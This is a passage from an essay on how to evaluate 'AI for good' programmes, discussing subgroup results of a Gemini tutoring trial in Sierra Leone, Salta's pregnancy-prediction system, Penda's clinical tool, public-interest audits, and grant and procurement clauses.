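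The results also differed by grade. Grade 8 pupils who used Gemini finished about 0.35 standard deviations ahead of those who did not, but grade 7 pupils who used it finished 0.078 behind. The grade 7 result is in the report's appendix, and Ghahramani doesn't mention it, though he does say stronger pupils benefited most. It comes from only 16 classes and is one of several comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. A minister should still see it before buying tablets for grade 7. The trial found no clear difference in benefit between girls and boys, or between good and poor readers.

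The gap can widen without making anyone worse off. If every pupil learns something and the strongest learn most, refusing the tutor would hold children back without helping any of them. But if pupils compete for a limited number of places at the next school, a child who gains 0.06 while her classmates gain 0.45 may lose a place she would otherwise have won. The ministry could give the weakest pupils extra time with a teacher, but only if someone has reported their results separately.

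Before a programme starts, evaluators should name the groups it could affect, including people outside it, such as data labellers. They should then publish a result for each group. A sponsor can evade this by choosing the groups after seeing the results, or by defining them so broadly that the average hides some people's losses.

### Terms, refusal and departure

The contract is the best evidence of what suppliers take. The researchers in Sierra Leone recorded 113,344 messages between pupils and Gemini, with consent from parents and pupils, and used software to remove personal details before the analysis. A parent might also ask how long Google will keep the messages and whether it may use them to improve its products. A vague phrase such as "service improvement" in a privacy notice can cover many uses of the data, and consent means little if a child who refuses misses the lesson. Payslips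 from the workers at the bottom of the supply chain are better evidence of labour conditions than a supplier's code of conduct.

A right to refuse an AI programme is most credible when somebody has used it. An evaluator can ask what happened to the last claimant who opted out, and who last switched the system off. Sponsors can fake this right by setting up an advisory panel that has no power to halt anything, or by offering an alternative so slow that nobody chooses it.

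To find out what would remain without the sponsor, a clinic or school can stop using the tool for a week and see what its staff can't do. In Sierra Leone, teachers said Gemini had taught them new ways to explain familiar topics, which they would still know if the programme ended. But one said "almost every blessed day, I must make sure that I use Gemini" to prepare lesson notes. That teacher may have become better at planning lessons or may now depend on the app, and a week without it would help to show which. A plan for the future is weaker evidence, because a sponsor can fake one with a letter of support from a ministry that has set no money aside.

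A programme can end and still have been worthwhile. Shi and colleagues would count a project as a success if it permanently improved how an organisation deals with a problem, even if nobody uses the software any more.

### Other tests

*Rethinking AI for Good* (Hardcastle, Raman and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting a public good test for quantum technologies to AI. The original test examines how diverse the research agendas are, what kinds of society they would support, and whom researchers work with. For AI, Hardcastle and colleagues would begin with the people a problem affects and the local practices that already deal with it. They would ask whether AI could help only after that, and would consider making a system smaller or using no AI at all. This approach deals well with who defined the problem and what the alternatives are, but they expect to revise it many times, and it sets no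 threshold for how large a benefit would be enough.

*AI for Whom?* (Moorosi, Sefala and Luccioni, 2023) proposes rebuilding the field around sustainability, so that projects take account of their own impacts and the conditions in which people will use them. *Bridging the Gap* (Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues, 2025) objects that researchers usually study AI's ethics and its environmental effects separately. A carbon estimate, for instance, typically ignores that the pursuit of ever larger models has also made them too expensive for most researchers. Sustainability is a good test of what resources a programme uses and whether it will last. It is less suited to judging a small welfare model, which could leave a family without food while using hardly any electricity.

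*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes the most practical of these tests, an audit. Outside auditors interview the people behind a system already in use and rate it against a list of criteria. A project must publicly justify why AI serves the public interest and works better than the alternatives. It must also promote equality, give affected people real influence, protect data, and let outsiders check its claims. The audit covers social, environmental and economic impacts, and gives environmental limits priority over economic goals. Projects receive no label, because Züger and colleagues don't think anyone can certify that a project is in the public interest.

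Such an audit could expose a programme that has no stated reason for using AI. But it relies on interviews, and the people who run or use a programme may overestimate its benefits, as the health workers in Kano probably did. An auditor therefore also needs a measured outcome.

### Two programmes under the test

Salta's system had failings that a better algorithm would not have fixed. It fails at the start, because the ministry and its partners defined teenage pregnancy as a problem of finding girls, and the province could have spent the money on the sex education it already owed them. Nobody measured whether the system prevented pregnancies or harmed the girls, and there is no evidence that a girl could have had her name removed from the list.

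Penda does much better. Korom and colleagues report that its earlier system of fixed rules could not handle the variety of cases its clinicians saw. The need therefore arose in its staff's own work before the AI was built, though there is no sign that patients helped to define it. Before developing its AI tool further, Penda reviewed 100 of the first version's responses and gave 85 of them one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale. In the later trial, people outside the consultation assessed the outcomes, and the effect did not vary detectably with patients' age or sex. The software sent notes to the model without patients' identifiers, and clinicians could ignore the advice.

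Two of the answers are weak, because the trial did not test what else the money could have bought and could not settle whether patients recovered more often. By the standard for a cheap, reversible tool, Penda can reasonably keep using this one while it monitors the results. A health ministry introducing the tool nationwide should give it to clinics in random order. A national programme could quickly reach the roughly 139,000 patients that Mateen thinks a trial would need.

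### Conditions in grants and contracts

Funders can put many of these demands in writing, and some already do. Lin and colleagues describe a call for research on AI and climate change in Africa that asked applicants who would benefit, what those people needed and how the project had involved them. The Mozilla Foundation asked applicants for an environmental justice award whether AI could help at all. But an applicant can answer such questions well and then do something else. The answers become binding only if the grant agreement repeats them and the funder can withhold money.

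The Sierra Leone trial shows that funders can impose such terms. The Gates Foundation's grant conditions put an open licence on any accepted manuscript that results, so anyone may reuse the text. But according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, neither the data nor the analysis code is available to others. The foundation could also require researchers to share anonymised test scores, so that someone outside Google could examine the grade 7 result.

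Public buyers have similar power. Amsterdam drew up standard clauses for buying algorithms, which oblige suppliers to explain a system and let the city inspect it. Model clauses for public buyers across the European Union later built on them. A city could enforce every transparency clause and still not know whether its residents were better off. It would also need clauses that require results for each group, provide funding for an independent evaluation, and let the city publish unfavourable findings and keep its data when it leaves the contract.

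Karya passes on the proceeds to workers when it resells speech data, which shows that a contract can give workers a lasting share. A charity or ministry could buy only from suppliers that pay workers a minimum rate, give them access to counselling, and require subcontractors to do the same. The buyer would need the right to speak to workers without their manager, since otherwise it would have to rely on the supplier's own account.

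A contract can't change who defined the problem, because that happened before anyone signed it. It also can't make a government want to help. Rethink Priorities advises funders of AI for governance to treat political will as a key condition, because technology can't make up for a lack of it and may create only the appearance of good government.

Paying suppliers by results could give them a reason to care about outcomes. But if a ministry paid a tutoring company for the average gain in marks, the Sierra Leone results suggest that the company would earn most by seeking out schools with strong pupils. The ministry could instead choose the schools itself and pay for the gains of pupils who started in the bottom third.
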